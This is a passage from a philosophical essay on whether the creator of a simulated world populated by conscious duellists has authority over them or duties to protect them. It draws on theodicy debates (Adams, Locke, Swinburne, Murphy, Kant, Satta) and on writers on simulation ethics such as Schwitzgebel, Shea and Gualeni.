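Many people would accept this trade, since the losers lose a little and the worst off gain a lot. The same arithmetic is harder to accept if the creator can add inhabitants. Suppose it removes duelling, music, weather and the taste of food, which all take a lot of computing power, and uses the freed capacity to run another 3,000 people. All 4,000 now score 15. The total, which is the measure the creator chose, has risen to 60,000, but every one of the original 1,000 is worse off, including the 100 whose dread supposedly justified the change.

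A creator who maximises the total may also leave people in misery. Suppose the 100 are attacked so often that their lives are worse for them than nothing and score minus 20, while the duellists still score 60, for a total of 52,000. If disarmament would lower the duellists to 55 and raise the 100 only to 20, the total would fall to 51,500, so the creator would reject it.

In *Horrendous Evil and the Goodness of God*, the philosopher Marilyn McCord Adams objects to this kind of reasoning when Christians use it to explain evil. She had complained in *Duns Scotus on the Goodness of God* (1987) that the usual defences of God at best show him to be good as a "producer of global goods" and neglect his goodness to the individuals who suffer. She argues that to be good to the people it makes, a creator must ensure that each of them has a life that is a great good to that person on the whole, and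 that excellence elsewhere in the universe cannot make up for a ruined life.

Adams is mainly concerned with what she calls horrendous evils, which are so bad that anyone would have reason to doubt whether a life that included them could be a great good to the person living it. One example is a truck driver who accidentally runs over his own beloved child. She asks whether it would console him to learn that God had accepted the accident to get the best available balance of good over evil. She thinks this explanation makes matters worse, because it suggests that whoever is in charge is indifferent to him. She also imagines people choosing whether to enter a possible world without knowing who they would be in it. In her view, it would be irrational to enter a world whose all-powerful manager let horrors ruin some people's lives. Someone choosing whether to enter the last version of the duelling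 world would have a one in ten chance of a life at minus 20.

Being hunted by one's neighbours every day for a century might be a horrendous evil, though a single sword wound that heals overnight probably is not. Adams allows that this varies between individuals, since "one bears easily what crushes another", and she gives great weight to how a life seems to the person living it. Her demand gives the creator a reason to help the 100 regardless of the effect on the total. It gives the 900 much less protection, because someone who loses a favourite pastime can still have a very good life. They would need a different objection to losing their five points.

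Adams believes that God can meet her demand even for people who suffer horrors, because closeness to God is so great a good that it can defeat those horrors within the person's own life. A simulator could give the victims in the duelling world more time and pleasanter surroundings, but closeness to the simulator would probably not be good enough to defeat what they had suffered. A creator that cannot repair a ruined life therefore has more reason than Adams's God to avoid ruining one.

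### Mill's refusal

An idea of the good can also be right for the creator and wrong for the inhabitants because they are different kinds of being. A creator that never tired or grew bored might find that the best life consisted of proving theorems, and be right about its own life. *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) describes a similar problem within one person. An uneducated labourer might come to love complicated proofs if he learned mathematics, but his educated self's desire for a difficult problem has little to do with what would make the labourer's life go well. If the desires of an educated version of the same man can be a poor guide to what is good for him, the tastes of another kind of being are likely to be a worse one.

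The creator might reply that its goodness is of a higher kind than the inhabitants can understand. Henry Mansel defended a similar view about God in *The Philosophy of the Conditioned* (1866). He held that God's goodness is related to God's nature as human goodness is to human nature, so the two kinds of goodness are analogous but not identical. For example, God's justice is that of the governor of everything, whereas a person's justice concerns a few limited relations to other people. On this view, people can easily misjudge what God does.

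John Stuart Mill had attacked the view a year earlier, in *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy*. If someone convinced him that God ruled the world on principles the highest human morality did not sanction, he would bear his fate as he could, but he would not call such a being good. He would use the word only in the sense in which he applied it to other people, and if the being could send him to hell for that, "to hell I will go". A review from the time, republished as *Mr. Mill on Sir W. Hamilton* (2016), remarked that several writers with opposite views had accused Mansel of teaching something close to immoral atheism, and concluded that he had either given great provocation or been very unlucky.

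Mansel replied that we already use "good" differently for different people. A good father has different duties from a good son, and a young son would be a fool to condemn everything his father did that he did not understand. Mansel asked whether God and man might differ as much as a father and a child.

He is right that goodness can require different things of beings in different positions. A creator may have to set the strength of gravity, and no inhabitant has a duty like that. But the example of the father works because we know what makes a father good. A good father cares how his son's life goes, in the ordinary sense, and the son can expect to understand his father's reasons when he is older. If a father made his son miserable for reasons that were unrelated to the son's welfare and would never make sense to him, we would not conclude that the father was good in a paternal way. Mill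 had also anticipated this reply. He argued that either God's goodness shares whatever makes ours goodness, in which case we may reason from one to the other, or it does not, and we should call it something else.

Mansel answered that he had never forbidden such reasoning and had only warned that it could go wrong. That is fair, but it does little to help a simulator. A father knows what being a son is like because he has been one. The creator of the duelling world has never died at noon and got up the next morning, so it too relies on an analogy when it reasons from its own good to the duellists' good. It could avoid the argument by giving up the claim to be good in Mill's sense, and the philosopher Mark Murphy denies that even a perfect being would be required to promote its creatures' welfare. But then it could no longer say that it was disarming the 900 for their own good.

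### Asking the duellists' better-informed selves

The view that the inhabitants' good depends on the inhabitants has to allow that they can be mistaken about it. The duellists might be in Lonnie's position. Perhaps they lose a few childhood memories each time they return from the dead, so gradually that nobody has noticed, and perhaps they would give up duelling if they knew. The creator would then know something important about their good that they did not. But they would be missing information, which the creator could simply give them.

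Disagreement among the inhabitants raises a different problem. If duelling is good for one person and bad for another, both can be right, which is an advantage over a theory that must declare one of them mistaken. But the creator can give them only one set of physical laws. Even if it knows what is good for each of 1,000 people, it needs a further principle to decide whose good should give way when they conflict, such as maximizing total good or Adams's demand. Railton's account of a person's good does not supply one.

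The most serious difficulty is that Railton's account seems to encourage the creator to speak for the inhabitants. The creator could concede that the 900 want their swords but claim that, on full reflection, they would want to be rid of them. Unlike most people who make such claims, a simulator could try to check. It could copy a duellist, give the copy all the relevant information, and ask what it wanted for the original. The copy's answer might not settle the question, and the creator could not decently delete the copy afterwards, because it would be a conscious individual with moral standing.

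Full information may be impossible. As Shemmer reports, Rosati and David Sobel argue that a fully informed person would have to know how events feel from within many different lives, and nobody can occupy conflicting points of view at once. Shemmer adds that the informed self needs some goodwill, because if it wants leisure for itself and hard labour for its original, it may just have a perverse wish to see the original suffer. The creator could require an inhabitant's informed copy to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the copy was supposed to help define.

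Shemmer also describes an informed self who converts to a religion that the evidence permits but does not require. Suppose the creator makes 100 copies of one duellist and informs them all equally well, and 60 become pacifists while 40 become even keener on duelling. The information does not settle whether duelling is good for him, so if the creator follows the 60 pacifists, it needs a reason to think that the majority of a man's copies has authority over him. The original duellist might say, as Rosati suggests in a similar case, that the better-informed person is not really him.

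Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, raises a related problem for anyone who tries to work out from outside what is good for someone. David is miserable in a foreign country and wants to turn on the radio, unaware of a music festival near his apartment. An observer might predict that an informed David would choose the festival because he already likes music, but that prediction rests on his present tastes. The observer might instead predict that he would come to love music if he knew more, but the actual David may feel nothing for music and have no reason to care. The creator of the duelling world faces the same choice. If it reasons from the tastes that the 900 already have, it will probably conclude that they should keep their swords. It can reach almost any conclusion if it reasons from the tastes they would acquire under its instruction,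 because those tastes depend on what it teaches them.

Shemmer suggests a limit that would restrain the creator without treating the inhabitants as infallible. Advice from a better-informed self must be something the actual person could in principle reasonably accept, at least on the word of someone they had good reason to trust who could see the justification. Otherwise, Shemmer says, it is an imposition rather than advice. A creator who thinks the duellists would agree with it if they knew more can explain what they are missing, either to them or to a few people they trust. If the duellists understand the explanation and still want to fight on Thursday, the creator has lost most of its evidence about what they would want on reflection.

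## The view that having made the inhabitants gives the creator authority

A creator that cannot persuade the duellists about what is good for them could instead claim authority over them because it made them. This offers an answer to Estlund's question about what makes somebody boss. The claim does not require the creator to know more than the duellists or to care about them, just as a potter may smash her own pots even if she is a poor judge of pottery.

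Philosophers and theologians have argued for centuries about whether making people gives the maker authority over them, as a potter has authority over a pot. They were thinking of God and parents, and a simulator resembles each in some ways.

### Property in what one makes

The English philosopher John Locke argues in section 6 of the second treatise of *Two Treatises of Government* that all human beings are God's property because God, an omnipotent and infinitely wise maker, made them. They should therefore last as long as God pleases, not as long as their neighbours please. Locke concludes that nobody may damage another person's life, health, liberty or possessions, or destroy himself.

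In the duelling world, this reasoning would give the creator a stronger case than realism or a theory of well-being did. Two friends who agree to a duel would be risking lives that belong to the creator, like two tenants who agree to burn down each other's rented houses. Their consent would not matter, because the owner has not consented. This reasoning would also protect the 100 who dread duelling from their neighbours, but not from the creator, which could do what it liked with its property.

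Locke did not think that everyone who brings a person into existence acquires this right. His first treatise attacks Sir Robert Filmer, who defended absolute monarchy by tracing the power of kings back to Adam's power over his children. Filmer held that every man is born his father's subject. Locke complains that Filmer gives no reason for this, and supplies the only one he has heard, that fathers have power over their children's lives because they gave them life.

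In sections 52 to 54 of the First Treatise, Locke answers the argument that fathers have authority over their children because they gave them life. He says that giving something does not always bring a right to take it back, and that fathers do not truly give life, because they have no idea how it works. A true maker would have to shape the parts of a living creature, fit them to their uses, put them together and add a living soul. Anyone who could do that "might indeed have some pretence [claim] to destroy his own workmanship". Locke challenges any father who thinks he has this skill to list the parts of his child's body, explain what they do, and say when sensation began and how the child thinks. The father should also be able to mend the child when it is out of order, or at least say what is wrong. Finally, a maker would have to intend what he made, and Locke doubts that one father in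 a thousand is thinking about children when he conceives one.

### Whether a programmer meets the standard

A programmer does much better on this test than a ploughman. The creator of the duelling world may well have intended it to have inhabitants. It can print out every number that describes them, and it repairs them overnight when they are killed. It could seem to be the first maker other than God with a claim to what it has made.

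But a creator could list every part of a person without knowing what the parts do. If it scanned human brains and copied them into the simulation, it would have a complete list but might have no idea why one brain enjoys swordplay and another dreads it. It could also restore a dead duellist from a saved record without understanding how the duellist's brain worked. And it would struggle to answer Locke's question about when sensation began, since philosophers still disagree about whether a simulated brain would have any.

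The creator may not have intended these particular inhabitants either, since they were born to earlier inhabitants over many generations. Locke remarks that even people who set out to have a child do little more towards making it than Deucalion, who in the Greek myth made people by throwing stones over his head. A creator that wrote some laws of nature and let the world run may have made its inhabitants more as Deucalion made people than as God does.

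Another problem is that the makers would have to share the authority. Locke argues that if begetting gave a father absolute power, he would have to share it with the mother, whose part in making the child is at least equal to his. If 200 people worked on the duelling world, each would have a share of the authority, as would the inhabitants' own parents. The 200 could sign a contract about which of them decides, but that would only settle the matter among themselves.

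Some future creator might work alone, design each inhabitant individually and understand them completely. Locke's concession would then apply to it, but so would his point about gifts. Someone who donates a kidney, for example, cannot ask for it back. Owning a person is also harder to justify than owning a pot, because the person has a competing claim to own themselves. And Locke's own argument is about a maker with infinite wisdom as well as infinite power, so we cannot infer from it what a maker with only the power could claim.

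### The rights of a benefactor

A creator might do better to appeal to what it has given the inhabitants. The philosopher Richard Swinburne (1995), in *The Problem of Evil*, makes this argument for God to help explain how a good God could permit evil. A parent may have a child's tooth filled, but a stranger may not do so without the parents' permission, even if the child's teeth would benefit. A parent may also send a daughter to a neighbourhood school she will not much enjoy because others will benefit from her being there. Swinburne thinks parents have such rights because they are the source of so much that is good in the child's life, and may take a little of it back. He argues that God gives far more than any parent and so has far greater rights, but must remain "on balance a benefactor".

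In *Why a Christian God would permit so much human suffering*, Swinburne (2025) places two limits on this right. The suffering must not outweigh the benefits that the person has received and can reasonably expect, and it must be the only way to make possible some comparable good, whether for the sufferer or for someone else. He defines "comparable" by expected value, so the probability of the good outcome times its goodness must be at least the probability of the bad outcome times its badness.

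This argument mainly supports leaving things alone. Swinburne thinks that people who could help but never seriously hurt one another would live in a "toy-world", with little real responsibility for each other. A creator could therefore leave the swords sharp so that the duellists have to decide for themselves how to treat someone who refuses to fight. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a rejected challenger walks away, with a goodness of 1, and a 10% chance that he attacks, with a badness of 5. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so the creator may allow the risk. If the attack has a badness of 12, the expected value is −0.3 and the creator may not. The result depends on how bad someone judges the attack to be, and the person who might get stabbed could reasonably want a say in that judgement.

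The creator could also use the argument to justify disarmament. If parents may send a child to a worse school for the neighbours' sake, perhaps a creator may take duelling away from the 900 for the sake of the 100. The duellists would still have good lives, so this stays within the first limit. It probably breaches the second, because the creator could help the 100 without disarming everyone, by making swords fail only against people who have declined to fight.

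The second limit tightly restricts simulators in general. A parent may let a dentist drill a child's tooth because there is no painless way to fix it. Swinburne acknowledges that God has no such excuse, so God may permit an evil only if it is logically impossible to get the good in any other morally permissible way. A simulator is nearly in God's position, because it could repair the tooth painlessly by editing the simulation. The more control it has over its world, the less of the suffering there it can justify as necessary.

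Swinburne also relies on libertarian free will, the ability to make choices that earlier causes influence but do not determine. He admits that some of his arguments fail if people do not have it. In a simulation where each state of the computer fixes the next, the inhabitants would not have it, so their creator could not cite its value as a reason for letting them hurt each other. Adding random numbers to the program would make their choices less predictable, but it is unclear whether it would make them freer.

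McNaughton, in *Is God (almost) a consequentialist?*, denies that giving someone greater benefits brings greater rights over them. Rich parents can give their children more than poor parents can, but they do not have more rights over them. Looking after someone mostly adds duties. Everybody must refrain from abusing a child, and the child's parents must also stop others from doing so. McNaughton also denies that carers can meet their duties by leaving their charges better off overall. A parent who refuses to educate a child cannot defend this by pointing to all the food, toys and affection the child got instead. Likewise, a creator that wrongs the duellists cannot excuse itself by pointing out that it gave them friends and bodies that heal overnight. On this account, a benefactor is owed some thanks but has only very limited rights to impose hardship.

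### A creator who announces that duelling is wrong

A creator that wants to stop duelling might announce from the sky that it is wrong, rather than alter the weapons. According to divine command theory, acts are wrong because God forbids them, so God's announcement would make duelling wrong, not just report that it was. A creator might claim the same power over morality in its own world. Duelling could then become wrong from one day to the next, even though it was no more harmful than before.

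The standard difficulty comes from Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. We can similarly ask whether the creator forbids duelling because it is wrong, or whether duelling is wrong because the creator forbids it.

If the creator forbids duelling because it is wrong, duelling was wrong before the creator forbade it. The duellists should therefore treat the prohibition as testimony and weigh it as they would anyone else's. Having made them may give the creator better information about how their world works, but that authority would come from its knowledge rather than from the act of making them.

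If duelling is wrong only because the creator forbids it, the creator could have commanded everyone to duel, and refusing would have been wrong. If the company running the duelling world sold it to a new owner who commanded duelling, the 100 would become wrongdoers because of a sale they knew nothing about.

The philosopher Robert Adams answered the objection that divine command theory makes morality arbitrary by proposing that an act is wrong if it goes against the commands of a *loving* God, who would not command cruelty for its own sake. This makes the theory less arbitrary, but it does little to support a simulator's authority, because the authority of the commands now depends partly on the commander's character, and someone can create a simulation without being loving. Most divine command theorists would probably not count a programmer as God anyway, because they mean a being on whom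 everything depends, including the programmer.

Swinburne takes a more moderate position, which McNaughton shares. They hold that fundamental moral principles are necessary truths that no command could alter, but that God's commands still matter because people owe God certain duties, especially gratitude. A command can therefore turn something optional into a duty, much as a host's request can give guests a duty to take off their shoes. A creator that had treated its inhabitants well could make a similar argument for its own commands.

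The creator could not ask for much on the basis of gratitude. A man whose aunt paid for his education owes her thanks and probably the occasional visit, but she cannot forbid him to play rugby. If the creator made the world to entertain an audience, the inhabitants may owe it less than the nephew owes his aunt. Even if gratitude did require the 900 to give up duelling, their failure to do so would not permit the creator to disable their swords.

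### A perfect being's freedom from human morality

A creator might reply that human ideas about carers and gratitude do not apply to it. Mark Murphy defends a similar view about God in *God's Own Ethics* (2017). Swinburne had argued that an all-knowing, all-powerful being would know what was morally best and, having no stray impulses, would do it. Murphy replies in *God is Not Best-Acting* (2022) that this argument works only if there are truths about what God morally ought to do, and he thinks there are none.

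Murphy distinguishes two kinds of reason. People must act on a *requiring* reason unless they have a reason not to. For example, someone crossing a room to get coffee has a requiring reason not to step on a colleague's toes. A *justifying* reason makes an action sensible, but nobody needs an excuse for ignoring it. A pleasant view could be a justifying reason to take the long way home. Murphy holds that the welfare of creatures gives God only justifying reasons, so God can rationally help them but needs no reason to refrain.

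To support this, Murphy looks at the main explanations of why humans have to care about each other's good. Followers of Hobbes appeal to our vulnerability and dependence on one another. Followers of Hume appeal to psychological dispositions that reason alone does not give us. Kantians, in the version Murphy finds plausible, start from the fact that each of us is just one person among others. Aristotelians appeal to what it takes to be an excellent member of our kind. None of these facts is true of God, so none of the explanations applies.

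Murphy also argues that creating gives the creator no new duty. He writes that "the only thing that happens in creation is causal", in a passage that Satta quotes and disputes in *Is There a Duty-Generating Special Relationship of Creator to Creature?* Making a promise commits a person to keeping it, but Murphy sees no comparable commitment in making a creature. He compares God to an artist, who need not treat her own paintings as more important than equally good paintings by other people.

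A simulator would find it hard to claim this freedom, because most of the explanations that don't apply to God would apply to it. A human simulator has human sympathies and belongs to a kind with standards of excellence, and a person who is callous towards 1,000 conscious beings falls short of those standards. It is also one person among others, as Chalmers's reversal of the roles shows. Only the Hobbesian explanation leaves it some freedom, since the duellists cannot hurt it and it does not need their help. But that explanation would leave the same freedom to a dictator with a strong enough army, which most people take as an objection to Hobbes.

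In Murphy's account, God is also the source of all the goodness in creatures, which is one reason Murphy doubts that their goodness could constrain God. A programmer cannot claim to be the source of its creatures' goodness, because it may have caused the duellists to exist but did not make conscious beings matter.

Even if Murphy's view did transfer to the creator of a simulation, it would not give the creator the authority it wants. Murphy thinks a perfect being may decline to help but would never intend evil, either as an end or as a means. A creator that struck duellists down with Bartle's Finger of Death to teach them a lesson would intend their suffering as a means. Murphy's view also fits awkwardly with a maker's claim to authority. If making someone is merely causal and so creates no duties, it is hard to see how it could create a right to their obedience.

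Swinburne (2023), in *Response to papers critiquing God's moral goodness*, replies to Murphy that the same very general moral principles apply to God and to humans, but apply differently depending on how much power each has. In an earlier passage that Murphy quotes, Swinburne says that a physician has a greater obligation to keep a patient alive when the patient's life depends almost entirely on that physician not making a mistake than when a mistake would probably make no difference. A creator that controls a world's physics is in the position of the physician on whom the patient's life depends. So even for Swinburne, who gives makers more rights than almost anyone else in this debate, making the inhabitants also gives the creator greater obligations.

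### Persons are not products

Immanuel Kant thought that bringing someone into existence gives the maker obligations to that person. In section 28 of *The Science of Right*, the first part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he argues that parents bring a child into the world by their own free choice and without the child's consent, so they are obliged to make the child content with its condition as far as they can. They may not destroy the child as if it were their property or abandon it to chance, because a being with freedom cannot be something that its parents manufactured.

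Kant's claim that we cannot understand how a physical process might produce a free being looks weaker in a simulation, where a programmer can point to the process and offer to explain the code. But Kant was concerned with how we must regard persons in practice. An inhabitant deciding whether to accept a duel still has to make up her mind, however well the programmer understands the program. The point about consent does not depend on any theory of freedom. Nobody asked the inhabitants whether they wanted to live in this world, and if that gives anyone grounds for complaint, it is the inhabitants rather than the creator.

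Kant's obligation also gives the creator reason to start with the 100, who are not content with their condition, rather than with the duellists. The 900 are already content with theirs, apart from the creator's plans for it.

In section 29, Kant does give parents the authority to manage and educate a child, but only until it can look after itself. A creator might object that its inhabitants never reach that point, since they would vanish if it turned off the computer. McNaughton distinguishes people who cannot make decisions for themselves from people who need others to provide for them, and this objection confuses the two kinds of dependence. Small children are dependent in both ways, but adult duellists only need the creator to keep the computer running. A hospital patient on a ventilator would also die without electricity, but can still refuse an operation.

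The Polish writer Stanisław Lem's story "Non Serviam" (Latin for "I will not serve") presents the inhabitants' side of the question. Published in the 1971 collection *A Perfect Vacuum*, it is written as a review of an imaginary book by a Professor Dobb, who raises thinking beings inside a computer and listens to their conversations without revealing himself. These "personoids" debate whether they have a maker and what they would owe him if they did. One argues that a maker who left his own existence in doubt could not justly punish anyone for failing to believe in him. On this view, the personoids' conduct towards each other is good or bad whether or not anybody made them, and choosing to serve a maker earns no extra merit.

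If the creator appeared in the sky over the duelling world, it would remove the doubt about its existence. This would defeat the personoid's argument that relies on that doubt, but not the other argument. If two friends did nothing wrong by duelling before they knew who had made them, it is not obvious why finding out would make it wrong.

Dobb does not think his personoids owe him anything. He could attach a second world to the computer, where he would reward those who had believed in him and punish the rest, but he considers this shameless egoism. He is more worried about the electricity bill, because sooner or later the university will tell him to switch off the machine, which will end the personoids' world. He intends to put this off as long as he can, and does not think he deserves praise for it.

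## The view that a creator must intervene to protect the inhabitants

Professor Dobb keeps his computer running and otherwise leaves his personoids alone. Several philosophers think a creator owes its inhabitants more than that, because making someone creates a duty to look after them. In their view, a creator that watches its inhabitants suffer and does nothing has wronged them.

This reverses what the creator of the duelling world has to justify. If it has a duty to protect the 100 who dread duelling, it needs an excuse for leaving them unprotected from their neighbours, rather than a justification for interfering.

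### The Game Master

Satta defends such a duty against Murphy's claim that creation is merely causal. His main example is a Game that lasts several years inside a large structure on earth. You have taken the job of Game Master, and you must fill a fixed number of places with people who have never heard of the Game and have not agreed to play. Everyone outside has a good life. The players keep their free will, but you control the circumstances they meet. The default settings include many hardships. Some might build character, but many benefit nobody. You could change any setting with almost no effort. You will never meet the players, and your employer does not care how you treat them.

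Satta thinks you have two obligations to the players. The first, which Murphy could accept, is not to fill their paths with pointless hardships. The second is to make the Game good enough to be worth their while, because you put them there without asking and can help them with almost no sacrifice. You might not owe them this if they had applied for places knowing the risks. Satta generalises the second obligation as the Welfare Promotion Principle: anyone who voluntarily places a sentient or rational being in wholly new circumstances without its consent, and can promote its welfare with virtually no sacrifice, has an obligation to do so.

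Three variants of the story refine the principle or answer an objection:

- In Game Master 2, you feel great pain whenever you help a player, so making the Game worthwhile for everyone would mean years of agony. Satta accepts that you would arguably no longer have to do it. A high enough cost can therefore override the obligation.
- Game Master 3 answers the objection that you and the players are equals, whereas a creator and its creatures are not. You are now an immortal non-human being who has never met a human or visited Earth. Satta thinks you owe the players just as much.
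- Game Master 4 answers the objection that the players are conscripts, taken from lives they already had, while nobody takes a creature away from anything by creating it. You now choose your players from a catalogue of human prototypes, and genetic engineers make them as adults. Your predecessor's settings will give most of them an agonising disease and send tornadoes to destroy whatever they build. You did not choose those settings, but Satta thinks you must still change them.

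Game Master 4 is already very close to a simulated world. It also covers a company that buys the duelling world from its original creator. The company could truthfully say that it never decided how much a sword wound should hurt, but it would still be responsible for leaving that setting unchanged.

The principle requires only that the creator provide circumstances in which a being's life is on balance worth living, unless the being ruins that life through its own free choices. In the milder version of the duelling world, the 100 have lives worth living, so the creator need not do anything for them. In the harsher version, constant attacks make their lives worse than no life at all, and the creator must act because the victims did not choose their misery.

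A creator that maximised total welfare might leave them in misery for the sake of the duellists. Satta rejects this kind of reasoning, citing Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", about a city that thrives only as long as one child suffers. He thinks no number of happy citizens could justify the arrangement, although one person's papercut might be acceptable for the sake of millions of people's well-being. If a creator could make flourishing creatures only by making others whose lives were not worth living, it should not create at all.

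For readers who disagree, Satta offers a weaker principle, under which the obligation to help lapses if not helping someone is necessary for other great goods. Even this would not excuse the creator of the duelling world, because the 900 can fight one another and do not need unwilling victims for their sport.

### What makers owe that strangers do not

*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) argues that creators owe the beings they make more than a life barely worth living. It first considers the opposing idea that these beings are in our debt. Suppose you build a robot with a fully human-like mind for $1,000 and pay $10 a month to maintain it. After a couple of years, you decide you would rather spend the money on a magazine subscription. When the robot objects to dying for this, you call it ungrateful, because you gave it two years of life and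 would never have built it if you had expected to pay for its maintenance for ever.

Schwitzgebel and Garza compare the creator to Ana and Vijay, whose son lives happily until his ninth birthday, when they kill him painlessly because they would rather spend the money on a boat. The parents could say that his life was happy and that they would not have had him if they had known they must support him until he was 18, but hardly anyone would accept this defence.

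Satta's principle doesn't explain what Ana and Vijay did wrong. Their son's life was well worth living, and supporting him for another decade would have required a large sacrifice from them. A maker's duties must therefore include more than helping the miserable when doing so takes little sacrifice.

Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that someone who intentionally makes a human-like being takes on responsibility for its welfare and owes it more than they would owe a human stranger, because the maker is responsible for its existence and usually for some of its features. For example, a maker who could set a being's default level of happiness would be much more responsible for its unhappiness than parents are for a gloomy child's.

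They compare a maker's obligations to those of an employer, a parent and a god. An employer's obligations are usually too weak. A parent's fit better when the being depends on its maker and is still developing, but less well if it has mature judgement from the start. A god's may fit best when the maker has profound control over both the being and its environment. They imagine a version of the computer game *The Sims* with conscious characters and a manager who can send disasters, raise the dead and return to an earlier save point. They think the manager would have a god's obligations, probably including a duty to ensure that the characters do not suffer needlessly.

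Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, extend the argument to artificial life, which includes software simulations, robots and hybrids such as xenobots, tiny machines built from frog cells. They suggest that creators may have special obligations to what they create, like those of an owner to a pet or a parent to a child. They also point out that the law already protects some animals very unlike us, since the United Kingdom extended its animal welfare law to octopuses, crabs and their relatives after a report concluded that they can feel pain.

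On this view, a creator has duties even to inhabitants that hold no values, such as the dogs in the duelling world if they feel pain. But the comparison with pets is a poor guide to how the creator should treat the 100 people. An owner decides what is best for a dog partly because the dog can't discuss it, whereas the people can discuss what is best for them.

### From theodicy to design

A creator with a duty to prevent needless suffering has to know which suffering is needless. Philosophers of religion have argued about this for centuries, because to offer a theodicy they have to explain why a good God would permit the suffering in our world. Shea (2017), in *The Problem of Evil in Virtual Worlds*, uses their theories to work out what kind of world a human creator may build.

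Shea starts from Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its user a lifetime of pleasant illusions. Many people would refuse to enter it because nothing they did there would matter. Shea's improved machine contains conscious inhabitants whom the user can really help or harm. However, the user can only make a difference to their lives if something can go wrong in them. This leads to an argument against building the machine:

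1. Any virtual world worth creating, from the user's perspective, will contain significant evil, such as suffering and frustrated desire.
2. It is wrong to create a world with significant evil when one has the power and knowledge to create one with less.
3. The user has that power and knowledge.
4. So it is wrong to create any virtual world that the user would find worth creating.

A successful theodicy would defeat the second or third premise. Shea examines three theodicies and finds that each supports a necessary condition for building a world responsibly, but that meeting these conditions is not enough to make the world acceptable.

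Theodicies based on free will support giving the inhabitants autonomy, including some power to frustrate one another. Shea thinks it would be highly immoral to write a law of nature compelling them to obey the user's spoken orders. But their autonomy does not excuse a creator who builds a violent world. The villains in a war game may be responsible for what they do, yet the creator could have given them a more peaceful society or a less aggressive psychology.

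Theodicies based on natural law give a creator a reason to make the world regular, since nobody can plan or act if anything might follow from anything. Regularity may make some accidents unavoidable, but it does not require a creator to include every disease and predator.

The third kind of theodicy tries to explain why God remains hidden. A user might also want to hide, so that the inhabitants treat them as an equal rather than a god. Shea thinks this cannot justify such a massive deception. Parents should not systematically deceive competent adult children about their genetic history, and creators must likewise leave the inhabitants some way to learn the truth about their world.

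In the duelling world, the inhabitants would therefore need enough freedom to wrong one another, and steel that behaves consistently. If the creator did change the steel, the inhabitants would need to be able to discover that somebody had changed it. Otherwise, their scientists might waste centuries looking for a natural explanation.

Shea also doubts that a creator could write a program to prevent every harm. The program would have to predict what happens next and work out from a computer's memory how well each inhabitant's life was going. This problem is less serious for a creator that only wants to stop attacks on people who have refused to fight than for one trying to prevent every harm, because a spoken refusal is much easier to detect than a decline in well-being.

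The creator also could not simply compensate the victims later. Shea considers an afterlife of unending pleasure, but it would closely resemble Nozick's original machine, and the victims would probably find it just as unsatisfying. A second world designed around each victim's needs would require new inhabitants, who would also suffer and need compensation.

### When a creator has an excuse

How much a creator must prevent depends partly on how much it can control. In the first of Gualeni's two cases for excusing benevolent creators, they cannot fully predict or correct what happens in their simulation. Inexperience then excuses them only once, because they must not run a similar simulation after seeing the results. Gualeni also imagines a simulation that the computer generates all at once, as a timeless object containing every moment of its history. By the time its creators could inspect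 it, the inhabitants would already have had all their experiences.

In the second case, the creators have complete control and could edit any event or rewind the world to a time before life began. Gualeni argues that benevolent creators with this power would remove the suffering, and that their only excuse for leaving it would be having forgotten that the simulation was on.

He goes further and suggests that editing could retroactively make up for suffering, since the inhabitants would not remember it and, in their experience, it would never have happened. This is hard to accept, because someone who undergoes an operation without an anaesthetic and then forgets it has still been in agony. A creator with complete control therefore probably cannot undo suffering, though it can prevent a great deal of it. Rewinding the world would also remove everyone born after the point to which it returned.

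The creator of the duelling world is closer to Gualeni's second case. It may not be able to predict every duel, but it can change the physics. It also knows about the 100, so it can no longer claim ignorance as an excuse.

Dainton, in *Natural evil*, argues that a simulated world has no "natural" evils, because its creator is responsible even for harms that no inhabitant causes by doing wrong, such as earthquakes and disease. If we live in a simulation, he says, the designers are to blame for our diseases in the same way that the designers of *Grand Theft Auto* are to blame for its violence. Crummett (2020), in *The real advantages of the simulation solution*, adds that our designers may have been malicious, reckless or merely indifferent. They may have been reckless, for example, if they did not realise that we would be conscious, since they must have known that there was some chance of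 it.

Dainton and Crummett try to clear God of blame for natural evil by blaming the simulators instead. Their solution would also make the creator of the duelling world responsible for more than it might expect. When one inhabitant stabs another, the creator is responsible for how much the wound hurts, even though the attacker is responsible for the blow.

Crummett notes that God may have allowed the simulators to do wrong because their freedom is valuable. The creator could try to give the same reason for leaving the duellists free. This might excuse the creator for allowing some of what the duellists do to the 100, but it does not excuse the creator's own choices about pain. As Shea's discussion of war games suggests, it also does not explain why the creator made a world in which so many people want to stab each other.

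Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's hope we're not living in a simulation*, uses a similar argument against Chalmers, who thinks that living in a large, stable simulation would not be much worse than living in an unsimulated world. Schwitzgebel replies that if our world is simulated, whoever runs it either cannot prevent things like tooth decay and the Holocaust or prefers not to. He thinks they more likely prefer not to, since a civilisation able to build a world could probably adjust it, and he concludes that our creators would be cruel or callous. That would make our world morally worse than an unsimulated one with the same suffering, just as it is worse for a child to die from murder or neglect than from an unforeseeable accident.

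A creator might reply that writing the laws of physics is easier than finding one dictator among the resulting particles. Schwitzgebel answers that a creator who could not even give Hitler a heart attack would have made a terrible design mistake, because a world full of conscious, suffering people "needs a good user interface." He therefore counts a lack of control as a further fault, not as the excuse Gualeni takes it to be. Schwitzgebel's view seems better for creators who expected conscious inhabitants, since a bus company cannot excuse a crash by saying it never fitted brakes. Gualeni's is more plausible for creators who had no reason to expect them.

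### Running a world and turning it off

Iain M. Banks describes another difficulty, called the Simming Problem, in his novel *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012). To predict how a society will behave, a forecaster may have to model its members so closely that they hope and suffer like the originals. The forecaster then cannot switch off the simulation once the forecast is complete, because that would be genocide. Gualeni also considers creators who, for this reason, cannot ethically stop a painful simulation.

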